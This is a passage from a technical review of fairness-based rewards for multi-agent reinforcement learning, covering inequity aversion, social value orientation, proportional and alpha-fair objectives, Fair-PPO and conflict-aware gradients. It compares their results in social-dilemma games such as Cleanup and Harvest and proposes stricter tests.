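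A grid search covered every combination of α and β from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.2, which made 121 pairs. Each pair had three runs of about five hours each. The best pair in Hangzhou was α = 0.6 and β = −0.2. A negative β rewards an agent for being ahead, which is the reverse of guilt.

| Reward | Average travel time in Hangzhou (seconds) | Average travel time in Jinan (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| CoLight alone | 349.1 | 314.9 |
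| With a guilt penalty only | 320.7 | 322.7 |
| With an envy penalty and a bonus for being ahead | 309.1 | 292.9 |

The best pair of weights cut travel time by about 11% in Hangzhou and 7% in Jinan. The Hangzhou figure is probably too favourable, because it is the best of 121 averages, each taken over only three runs. Even if all the pairs were equally good, the best result would be about 2.6 standard errors better than the mean, on average, by chance alone. The Jinan figure would be stronger evidence if the weights chosen in Hangzhou were used there unchanged, but Hassanjani and colleagues don't say whether they were.

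The guilt penalty alone helped in Hangzhou but did slightly worse than no penalty in Jinan. So whether a penalty helps can depend on the city, even when the task, the learning algorithm and the kind of reward stay the same.

It is also doubtful whether the winning reward has much to do with fairness. With two agents and no smoothing, α = 0.6 and β = −0.2 give these utilities:

- when i is behind: 1.6xᵢ − 0.6xⱼ
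- when i is ahead: 1.2xᵢ − 0.2xⱼ

In both cases an agent gains when the other does worse, so the reward is competitive. Hassanjani and colleagues suggest that it worked because only the agents that are behind have a reason to change their behavior. It may also have worked because subtracting the others' rewards removes the effect of overall traffic, which no single intersection controls, and so makes learning easier. Hassanjani and colleagues didn't check whether the task is a social dilemma, and if it isn't, we can learn little about cooperation from the result.

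### What a fair test would look like

In a fair test, researchers would predict from a game's structure which penalty should help, fix the weights, and then run games they had not used to choose either. The retest by Mohamed and colleagues meets this standard only in part, because they used new random seeds for the final runs but kept the games and group sizes for which they had tuned the weights. Demir and colleagues checked their weights in games with equal agents before making the agents unequal. This was a test under new rules, but in the same two games.

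The prediction could follow the rule proposed in 2018, that guilt helps in public goods problems and envy helps in commons problems. The theory suggests a different rule for guilt, that it should help only where agents defect mainly out of greed, because it reduces greed but not fear. The Schelling diagrams of Guo and colleagues show greed in Cleanup and fear in Harvest, so this rule also fits the 2018 results.

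The two rules make opposite predictions for Mushrooms, another of the nine games, where some mushrooms reward only the agents that didn't eat them. The 2018 rule predicts that guilt will help, because eating these mushrooms contributes to a public good, but the greed rule predicts that it won't, because the game's diagram shows fear. In Coop Mining, agents can mine iron alone or more valuable gold together. The greed rule predicts that guilt will help in this game, because its diagram shows mainly greed.

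A game's structure can be hard to determine. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* concluded that a closely related mushroom game isn't a social dilemma. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same kind grow, so even a selfish agent does better in the long run by eating the kind that benefits everyone. Selfish agents didn't learn to do this unless they trained in groups whose size increased gradually. The same study found that defecting in Harvest gives an agent more reward than cooperating, however many others cooperate, whereas Guo and colleagues found that this advantage disappears when everyone else cooperates. A Schelling diagram depends on which trained policies stand for cooperation and defection, so a fair test would require drawing the diagram with several sets of policies before training any agent with a penalty.

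Using one fixed β for every game wouldn't work, since Mohamed and colleagues needed very different values in Cleanup and Escape Room. But if λ is 0.975, guilt at those values cancels similar shares of a selfish gain, about 68% of the value of an apple for the leading agent in Cleanup and about 83% of the value of leaving in Escape Room. A designer could instead fix this share in advance. Setting it to three quarters would have given workable weights in both games, though the rule is derived from those two games and would need testing.

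The test for envy should also vary the fine. Under the assumptions used earlier (α = 5 and four companions equally far ahead), an envious agent gains by firing when the others lead by about 3 apples or more, whether the fine is 50 or 5. With the smaller fine, each hit would lower the group's total by 6 points instead of 51, but it would also give selfish agents much less reason to change. If envy helps in Harvest only with the larger fine, the 2018 result depends heavily on the designers' choice of fine.

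Tests should also compare inequity-averse agents with selfish learners, agents that share a fixed part of their rewards, and agents whose own reward is only rescaled. Each comparison group should receive as much tuning as the inequity-averse agents.

A test needs more games than any of these studies used. Of the nine games that Guo and colleagues provide, five are Cleanup, Coins or versions of Harvest, which researchers have already used to choose weights for inequity aversion. The other four are too few, because someone who tossed a coin to guess whether a penalty would help in each game would get all four right one time in 16. With eight new games, a rule could be wrong about one and still be unlikely to have succeeded by chance, since a guesser would get at least seven right only about 3.5% of the time.

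## Other rewards built on fairness

Inequity aversion penalises gaps between agents' rewards. Other methods also train agents to account for how a group divides its rewards, but they define fairness differently. Some build fairness into an agent's own reward, others into an objective for the whole group or into the rule that updates the agent's policy. They also differ in whether they share a weakness of inequity aversion, which does not penalise a group whose members all receive equally low rewards.

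### A preferred ratio of rewards

Psychologists use social value orientation to describe how people like to divide resources between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, turned it into a reward for learning agents. They compute a reward angle,

θ = arctan(ē / eᵢ)

where eᵢ is agent i's smoothed reward and ē is the average smoothed reward of the others. The angle is 0° if only agent i has earned anything, 45° if it has earned as much as the others' average, and 90° if only the others have earned. Each agent has a target angle θ* and trains on

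uᵢ = rᵢ − w |θ* − θ|

Suppose Ann has a smoothed reward of 3 and the others average 1. Her angle is 18°, which is 27° below a target of 45°. With w = 0.2 and angles in radians, she loses 0.09 points per step. The penalty doesn't fade while nobody eats, because all smoothed rewards then shrink at the same rate, which narrows the gaps between them but leaves their ratio, and so her angle, unchanged. After 100 steps in which nobody eats, Ann has lost the value of nine apples.

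McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode. In uniform populations all agents had the same target. In mixed populations the targets varied around a mean, with a standard deviation of 5.6° to 11.3°. The agents played Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. The returns below appear to be totals for all 30 agents.

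| Target angles | Return in HarvestPatch | Equality | Return in Cleanup | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The uniform altruists earned a lot of reward, but a few agents got most of it. When every agent wants the others to have all the reward, they can't all succeed, so most of them did the unrewarded work while a few ate. The mixed populations with a mean of 75° avoided this split and had by far the best result in Cleanup.

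McKee and colleagues attribute the result to the mixture, but they trained no uniform population at 75°, so the angle itself may explain it. Mixing made little difference at 45°, the only mean angle where the table allows a direct comparison. Among the mixed populations in HarvestPatch, a wider spread of angles was associated with a higher median return when the mean angle was high (p = 0.03). The same effect was not significant in Cleanup (p = 0.30).

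The uniform 45° populations are also relevant to inequity aversion, which McKee and colleagues consider a similar approach. These agents aimed for equal rewards and earned almost nothing in Cleanup, where guilt had succeeded in 2018. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the angle penalty is equally strong whether an agent is ahead or behind, and the researchers had chosen w using altruistic populations. But it shows that a target of equal rewards can do very little to make agents clean the river.

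The researchers studied one successful mixed population in each game to see how the angles affected behaviour. Agents with higher angles were less likely to eat the last apple in a patch, and they stayed farther apart. In Cleanup, they cleaned more and were more likely to leave for the river while there were still apples to eat.

### The same angle as a weight

A later version of social value orientation uses the angle in a different formula. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained agents on

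uᵢ = rᵢ cos θ + r̄ sin θ

where r̄ is the average reward of the others at the same step, without smoothing. There is no target ratio here. An agent at 45° values the others' average as much as its own reward, and it gains whenever anyone earns more, even if the gap widens. Despite the shared name, the 2020 formula rewards a particular division, while this one rewards altruism.

In a group of N agents, each agent gives a companion's reward tan θ/(N − 1) times the weight of its own. With seven agents, an angle θ of 72° makes each companion's reward count about half as much as the agent's own. When Guo and colleagues later tested shared rewards in Cleanup, agents earned the most with this setting.

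Madhushani and colleagues wanted training partners for other agents that behave differently from one another. In their two-player games, players gather green or red resources, which stand for cooperation and defection, and then meet to receive a payoff that depends on what each has gathered. Four selfish agents gathered similar mixtures of the two resources, while four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° gathered clearly different mixtures. The same was true of five agents in a mushroom game.

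The researchers then trained a selfish learner against each set of partners and tested it with unfamiliar partners. They scored agents from 0 for the worst in a scenario to 1 for the best, then averaged the scores over scenarios.

| Game | Trained with varied angles | Trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
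| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

Varied partners helped slightly in two games and hurt in the other two, but each score comes from only three training runs. In Stag Hunt, the learner did develop a useful tendency to cooperate with cooperators and defect against defectors.

The learner always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the payoffs were 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 for a player who defected against a cooperator, who got 0. Under the formula, a partner does better by cooperating if its angle is above 34° and by defecting if its angle is 0° or below, whatever the learner does. All four partners fell in one of these ranges, so none had a reason to make its choice depend on the learner's, and the learner's best reply was to defect.

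The calculation also shows an advantage over inequity aversion. A large enough angle removes both greed and fear, whereas guilt removes only greed.

### How people judge such agents

In *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*, McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) had 501 people play Coins with trained agents. As in the version described earlier, a player loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. The agents had an angle of either 0° or 45°. Each type also had a clumsy version, in which the researchers replaced half of the agent's chosen actions.

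In the first of three studies, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds and earned 10 cents per point. They rated the 45° agents as much warmer and the steady agents as more competent. They preferred both 45° agents to both selfish ones. Of the two selfish agents, they preferred the clumsy one.

Ratings of warmth and competence predicted people's preferences better than their scores did, which suggests that the extra money people keep when a partner doesn't take their coins doesn't fully explain whom they prefer. The ratings were also the better predictor in the third study, where 301 people each played one round with an agent and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. The study had no inequity-averse agents, so it is unclear whether people would also like an agent that holds back only when it is ahead.

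### Fairness in the objective

The more recent methods apply a fairness formula to the returns agents expect over a whole episode, so they don't need smoothed rewards. Wei and colleagues' mixture of altruism and fairness was an early example.

Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, use proportional fairness, an idea from telecommunications. It favours the outcome with the largest sum of logarithms of the agents' returns, which is also the outcome with the highest Nash welfare if all returns are positive. Agent i maximises the expected value of

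log Vᵢ + κ Σⱼ log Vⱼ

where Vⱼ is the return agent j can expect from the start of the episode and the sum runs over the other agents. The altruism level κ runs from 0 (selfish) to 1 (everyone counts equally). Because of the logarithm, an extra apple counts in proportion to 1/Vⱼ, so it is worth five times as much to the objective when it goes to an agent with 2 apples instead of one with 10.

For two players, the paper proves that mutual cooperation is an equilibrium if

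κ ≥ (log T − log R) / (log R − log S)

The payoffs must be positive, so we add 1 to each payoff in the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, which gives T = 5, R = 4, P = 2 and S = 1. The threshold is then κ = 0.16, but mutual defection remains a second equilibrium until κ reaches 0.76.

If we add 10 to the original payoffs instead of 1, the threshold for cooperation rises to 0.28, although selfish players have the same incentives in both games. A designer who uses logarithms therefore has to decide what counts as zero. Inequity aversion doesn't have this problem, because adding the same amount to everyone's payoff leaves the gaps between players unchanged.

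Xu and colleagues tested the method in Cleanup with seven agents and short episodes of 100 steps. With κ = 1, the group ate about 120 apples per episode and shared them fairly evenly. A group that maximised the plain sum of returns ate about 40. Two agents ate nearly all of those, so equality was about 0.2.

The plain sum was a weak baseline, because a fully common reward also did much worse than partial sharing in Guo and colleagues' tests of Cleanup, and this comparison leaves out partial sharing. Full altruism (κ = 1) wasn't the best setting for the logarithmic objective either. The group with κ = 0.7 ate the most apples, and the group with κ = 1 did worst on both apples and equality.

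Xu, Lemlouma and colleagues (2026), in *α-fair Heterogeneous Agent Reinforcement Learning*, replace the logarithm with a family of functions:

U(x) = x^(1−α) / (1 − α), or log x if α = 1

This α sets how strongly the objective favours whoever has least, and is not the envy weight. At α = 0 the objective is the group's total, at α = 1 it is proportional fairness, and as α grows without limit only the worst-off agent counts. All agents maximise the same sum, Σ U(ν + Vᵢ), where ν is a small constant that keeps the expression positive (0.1 in the experiments). Wei and colleagues' formula has the same structure, with their ρ equal to 1 − α, but it gives an agent's own reward a separate weight.

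The agents update their policies one after another in random order, and each takes the earlier updates into account. Xu and colleagues prove that in the idealised version of this procedure the objective never falls, and the policies approach a point where no agent can raise the objective by changing alone. Such a point can be far from the best outcome. For example, if Cleanup required two cleaners, a group with none could get stuck, because one agent cleaning alone would achieve nothing.

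The experiments compared fair objectives with α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 against a shared total reward. In Harvest, the fair objectives gave more equal results and slightly more apples. In Cleanup, higher values of α also made the results more equal but added very few apples, and the earlier logarithmic method seemed to do better despite having no guarantees. Training became unstable above α = 1, when almost all the weight falls on the poorest agent and the group's learning depends on an agent that may not have learned anything yet.

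The June paper also criticises inequity aversion for using rewards that depend on past events, which breaks a standard assumption of the theory. This criticism holds for agents that can't see the smoothed rewards. When agents can see them, as they could in 2018, the current state contains all the history the penalty needs. The α-fair methods have stricter requirements. Their theory assumes that all rewards are positive, which rules out fines, and that every agent sees the full state of the game.

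### Gaps between groups

La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, compare groups instead of individuals. Their method, Fair-PPO, is for cases where some agents have a disadvantage that shouldn't affect what they earn. In its simplest form, it subtracts this penalty from the usual PPO objective:

λ ( a |G₁ − G₀| + b |V₁ − V₀| )

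G₁ and G₀ are the two groups' average total rewards in the last episode, and V₁ and V₀ are their members' average expected future rewards. The weights a and b (α and β in the paper) set the importance of past and expected gaps, respectively. Other versions compare only agents with the same legitimate characteristic, or are based on what would happen if the disadvantage were reversed.

The formula as printed has a problem. PPO learns by calculating how changes to the network's weights affect the objective. Rewards from a finished episode no longer depend on those weights, so the first term would have no effect on learning. Training could reduce the second term by making the forecasts more equal without changing what anyone earns. The published code may apply the penalty in a way that avoids this.

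One test used Allelopathic Harvest, where two teams grow berries of different colours and half of each team can move only every other turn. Several settings of Fair-PPO reduced the gap between fast and slow agents but usually lowered reward. Agents under the fairest settings spent more time ripening berries, which mainly helps others. An older fairness method called FEN had the smallest gap, but its agents ate until the berries ran out. They earned far less than agents trained with the other methods, and their individual earnings were less equal.

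The second test was a simulated hospital in which three agents assign patients, escorts and doctors. The gap is between patients with and without a mobility impairment. SOTO, another earlier method, trains each agent on both its own reward and an α-fair objective.

| Method | Patients treated per day | Reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 106 | 6.8 |
| Fair-PPO (a = 0.5, b = 0.25) | 69 | 5.3 |
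| SOTO | 240 | 9.1 |
| FEN | 223 | 11.8 |

Fair-PPO cut the gap by 22% compared with plain PPO but treated 35% fewer patients. Some of that drop may be due to chance, since another table in the paper shows plain PPO treating only 64 patients a day. SOTO treated more than twice as many patients as plain PPO but had a larger gap. Impaired patients may well have been better off under SOTO, but the gap alone can't show this.

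### Fairness in the learning update

Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, leave the rewards alone and change how agents learn from them. Each agent calculates two gradients, which are the directions of change in its policy that would most quickly raise its own return and the group's average return. If the two broadly agree, the agent follows a weighted mixture. If they conflict, it follows one of them, after removing the part that would harm the other:

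- An agent that earns less than the average follows its own gradient, without lowering the group's return.
- An agent that earns more than the average follows the group's gradient, without lowering its own return.

Suppose Ann's policy has only two adjustable numbers, her own gradient is (1, 0), and the group's is (−1, 1). If she is behind, she moves in the direction (0.5, 0.5), which raises her own return and leaves the group's unchanged. If she is ahead, she moves in the direction (0, 1), which raises the group's return without changing her own.

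Kim and Sycara prove that small enough steps lower neither the agent's own return nor the group's average. They also prove that the gap between the two shrinks to zero if conflicts keep occurring while a gap remains, though they acknowledge that this condition may fail. The first proof considers only one agent's update at a time, so Bob's update can still lower Ann's return even when it doesn't lower his own or the group's average.

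Their first test shows that the two results can be incompatible. In Unfair Coins, 15 of every 16 coins are green, so the green agent earns far more than the red one if each takes only its own colour. The red agent can catch up by taking green coins, but the green agent loses 2 points each time. The next table gives the best outcomes under the α-fair objectives for every 16 coins, if the agents collect them all.

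| Objective | Green coins taken by red | Green agent | Red agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (total) | 0 | 15 | 1 | 16 |
| α = 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 15 |
| α = 1 (proportional) | 2 | 9 | 3 | 12 |
| α = 1.5 | 2.5 | 7.4 | 3.5 | 10.9 |
| Worst-off agent only | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 9 |

Two agents with equal returns can earn at most 9 points together. Once a pair earns more than that, it can't become equal without lowering the total, which the first theorem rules out. In the experiment, the two agents ended up with nearly identical returns, and the poorer one earned more than under any other method. So they either never found the more productive outcomes or didn't improve as steadily as the theorem implies.

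Kim and Sycara also ran inequity-averse agents, so theirs is one of the few direct comparisons. In both Cleanup and Harvest, two of the four agents started closer to the apples. The table shows equality averaged over four runs.

| Method | Unfair Coins | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own return only | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.86 |
| Group's average return | 0.53 | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Inequity aversion | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.91 |
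| Conflict-aware gradients | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.91 |

In Cleanup, the inequity-averse agents failed to learn effectively. Agents trained with the new method earned as much on average as agents trained on the group's average return, and the poorest of them earned much more than the poorest agent in that group. In Harvest, inequity aversion produced the most equal returns of all seven methods by a small margin, but its agents earned little.

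This is weak evidence against inequity aversion, because Kim and Sycara don't state the weights they used for it, and the formula they print compares rewards at the current step without smoothing. Their own method used a different mixing weight in each game.

### One set of outcomes under every rule

Suppose Ann, Bob and Cleo can end up with returns of (10, 10, 2), (6, 6, 6) or (2, 2, 2). The next table shows how much Ann and Cleo value each outcome under the rules that give each agent its own score. Each rule compares final returns once. The weights are α = 1 and β = 0.5 for inequity aversion, w = 10 for the target angle, κ = 0.5 for proportional fairness, and 0.25 for the past gap in Fair-PPO. For Fair-PPO, Cleo is the only member of the disadvantaged group.

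| Rule | Ann in (10, 10, 2) | Cleo in (10, 10, 2) | Either in (6, 6, 6) | Either in (2, 2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | 8 | −6 | 6 | 2 |
| Target angle of 45° | 7.6 | −3.9 | 6 | 2 |
| Weighted sum at 45° | 11.3 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| Proportional fairness with altruism | 3.80 | 3.00 | 3.58 | 1.39 |
| Fair-PPO | 8 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

Cleo prefers (2, 2, 2) to (10, 10, 2) under inequity aversion, the target angle and Fair-PPO. She has 2 points either way, so she would make the others lose 16 points in total without gaining any herself. Ann prefers (10, 10, 2) with these weights, but if β were above 2, she too would prefer (2, 2, 2).

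The fairness terms of these three rules are zero in both equal outcomes, (2, 2, 2) and (6, 6, 6), so the second is better only because the agent's own reward is higher.

The weighted sum and proportional fairness never favour equal poverty, because their scores rise whenever anyone gains. The same is true of the α-fair objectives, which give one score to the whole group:

| Objective | (10, 10, 2) | (6, 6, 6) | (2, 2, 2) |
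|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 (total) | 22 | 18 | 6 |
| α = 0.5 | 15.5 | 14.7 | 8.5 |
| α = 1 (proportional) | 5.30 | 5.38 | 2.08 |
| α = 1.5 | −2.68 | −2.45 | −4.24 |
| Worst-off agent only | 2 | 6 | 2 |

As α rises past about 0.9, the preferred outcome changes from (10, 10, 2) to (6, 6, 6). Equal poverty, (2, 2, 2), always ranks last, except that it ties with (10, 10, 2) when the objective depends only on the worst-off agent.

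Conflict-aware gradients don't score outcomes, but they restrict how agents can move between them. A change from (2, 2, 2) to (6, 6, 6) benefits everyone, so the individual and group gradients agree. From (10, 10, 2), Ann and Bob would follow the group's gradient only as far as they could without losing anything themselves, so they would not give up 4 points each to reach (6, 6, 6).

### Which rules an agent can follow on its own

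A designer who controls only one agent can't use all of these methods.

| Method | What training requires | Can one agent use it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Inequity aversion | Everyone's rewards, or estimates of them | Yes |
| Social value orientation, both versions | Everyone's rewards | Yes |
| Conflict-aware gradients | Everyone's rewards | Yes, but equal returns require everyone to use it |
| Proportional fairness with altruism | Forecasts of every agent's return | Yes, if it can make the forecasts |
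| Fair-PPO | Group membership and a centrally calculated gap | Only if someone supplies the gap |
| α-fair objective | The full state, everyone's forecasts and updates in turn | No |

The α-fair method depends most on a central trainer. Its guarantees hold only if all agents maximise the same objective and update in a coordinated order, so they would no longer hold if even one agent had a different owner.

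The rules that an agent can use on its own differ in how they make the agent respond to exploitation. Suppose Cleo does the cleaning and the outcome so far is (10, 10, 2). With only guilt, she has the same incentives as a selfish learner. With the weighted sum at 45°, an apple for Ann or Bob is worth half as much to her as one of her own, however far behind she falls, so she may keep cleaning for free riders indefinitely.

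Proportional fairness lies between the two. With κ = 0.5 and equal returns, Cleo values one of her own apples as much as two of anyone else's. When the others have returns of 10 each and she has 2, she values it as much as ten of theirs. She therefore gradually stops working for the others as they pull ahead, and values their apples more again if she catches up. This might protect a cooperative agent without making it stop cleaning the river immediately, but Xu and colleagues trained only groups in which every agent had the same objective.
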